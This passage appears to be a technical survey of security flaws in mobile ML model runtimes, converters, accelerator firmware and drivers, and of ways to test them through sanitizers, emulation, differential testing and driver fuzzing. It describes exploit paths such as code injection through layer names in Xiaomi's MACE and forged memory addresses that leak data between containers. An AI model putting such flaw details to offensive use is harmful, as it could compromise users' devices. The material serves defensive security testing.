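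CVE-2022-41894 is a flaw in TensorFlow Lite's code for a three-dimensional convolution. The code moved through its output by the number of input channels instead of the number of output channels, so it could write outside the buffer if the two differed. The flaw affected only programs that used TensorFlow Lite's slower reference code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-936* (2026) credits Thibaut Goetghebuer-Planchon of Arm with reporting it.

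Other runtimes read `.tflite` files too. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-42627* describes how Arm NN calculated the number of elements in a tensor in 32 bits, which could make it read past a buffer while preparing the model. Release Alert's *CVE-2026-6839* and *CVE-2026-6840* report that Samsung's ONE runtime failed to check text offsets and operator numbers, respectively. Testers could therefore take malformed files that broke one runtime and try them on the others.

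### Vendor converters and accelerator firmware

The 2019 talk by Li and colleagues describes flaws in several vendors' tools. Qualcomm's converter truncated a dimension of 2³² to zero, and the app crashed when it ran the model. Tencent's NCNN didn't check whether a layer used its own output as its input, so such a layer caused endless recursion. Xiaomi's MACE inserted layer names into C++ code and compiled it on the developer's computer. A malicious name could therefore add code to the finished model, and that code would run on users' phones.

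The most unusual flaw was in an unnamed accelerator vendor's model format, which stored the memory addresses of a model's input and output in the file. The researchers changed these addresses to leak data between two containers and alter results. The software should have checked that each address belonged to the model's own memory.

An accelerator runs its own firmware and receives commands from a driver in the phone's operating system. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0150* (2026) describes a flaw in the firmware of the EdgeTPU, Google's accelerator. An integer overflow in the command that executes a graph could cause an out-of-bounds write. The attacker must already have root privileges, so the flaw would be useful only as a later step in an attack.

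### Testing without the source code or the device

If the runtime's source is available, a tester can compile it for a desktop computer with sanitizers. The crash traces in the ExecuTorch audit come from a Mac. But a desktop test can miss errors specific to smaller processors. For example, a tensor of 2³⁰ four-byte numbers needs 2³² bytes, a size that a 64-bit program can represent but that overflows to zero in a 32-bit program. A tester should therefore also build a 32-bit version.

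A tester without source code can start by unpacking the app to see which native libraries and model files it contains. Liu and colleagues automated much of this step for Android. The tester can then run a closed library in a debugger, as Li and colleagues did to trace Qualcomm's error to one function. A processor register held the correct dimension, but the converter used its lower 32 bits, which were zero.

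Emulation lets a computer run code compiled for another processor. A tester can load a device's firmware into an emulator, place a generated model in memory and start execution at the function that reads the model. The emulator can restore the starting state after each test and check for invalid memory accesses. *BaseSAFE* (2020) uses emulation to fuzz the firmware that handles a phone's cellular connection. An emulator for a device with an AI accelerator would also have to imitate the accelerator's responses, which is difficult if the vendor hasn't documented them.

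Differential testing of the phone's main processor against its accelerator requires the real hardware but no source code. Luo and colleagues found a large difference even between two ordinary processors, without testing an accelerator. When they ran 100 variations of their three operator groups with MNN, all passed on an Intel-type processor but only about 45% passed on ARM. An accelerator may need a looser limit than 0.1%, because many accelerators calculate with less precise numbers. If the results still differ too much, the tester can move operators back to the main processor one at a time to find the faulty one.

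Drivers need their own fuzzer because an app's normal calls reach only some of their commands. *Security Audit of intel ICE Driver for e810 Network Interface Card* (2025) describes DIFUZE, which analyzes a kernel driver's source code to find its commands and the structure of their arguments, then sends generated commands to a real device and checks for crashes. This could work for an accelerator's driver if the vendor publishes its source code, even if the firmware and the rest of the software are closed.
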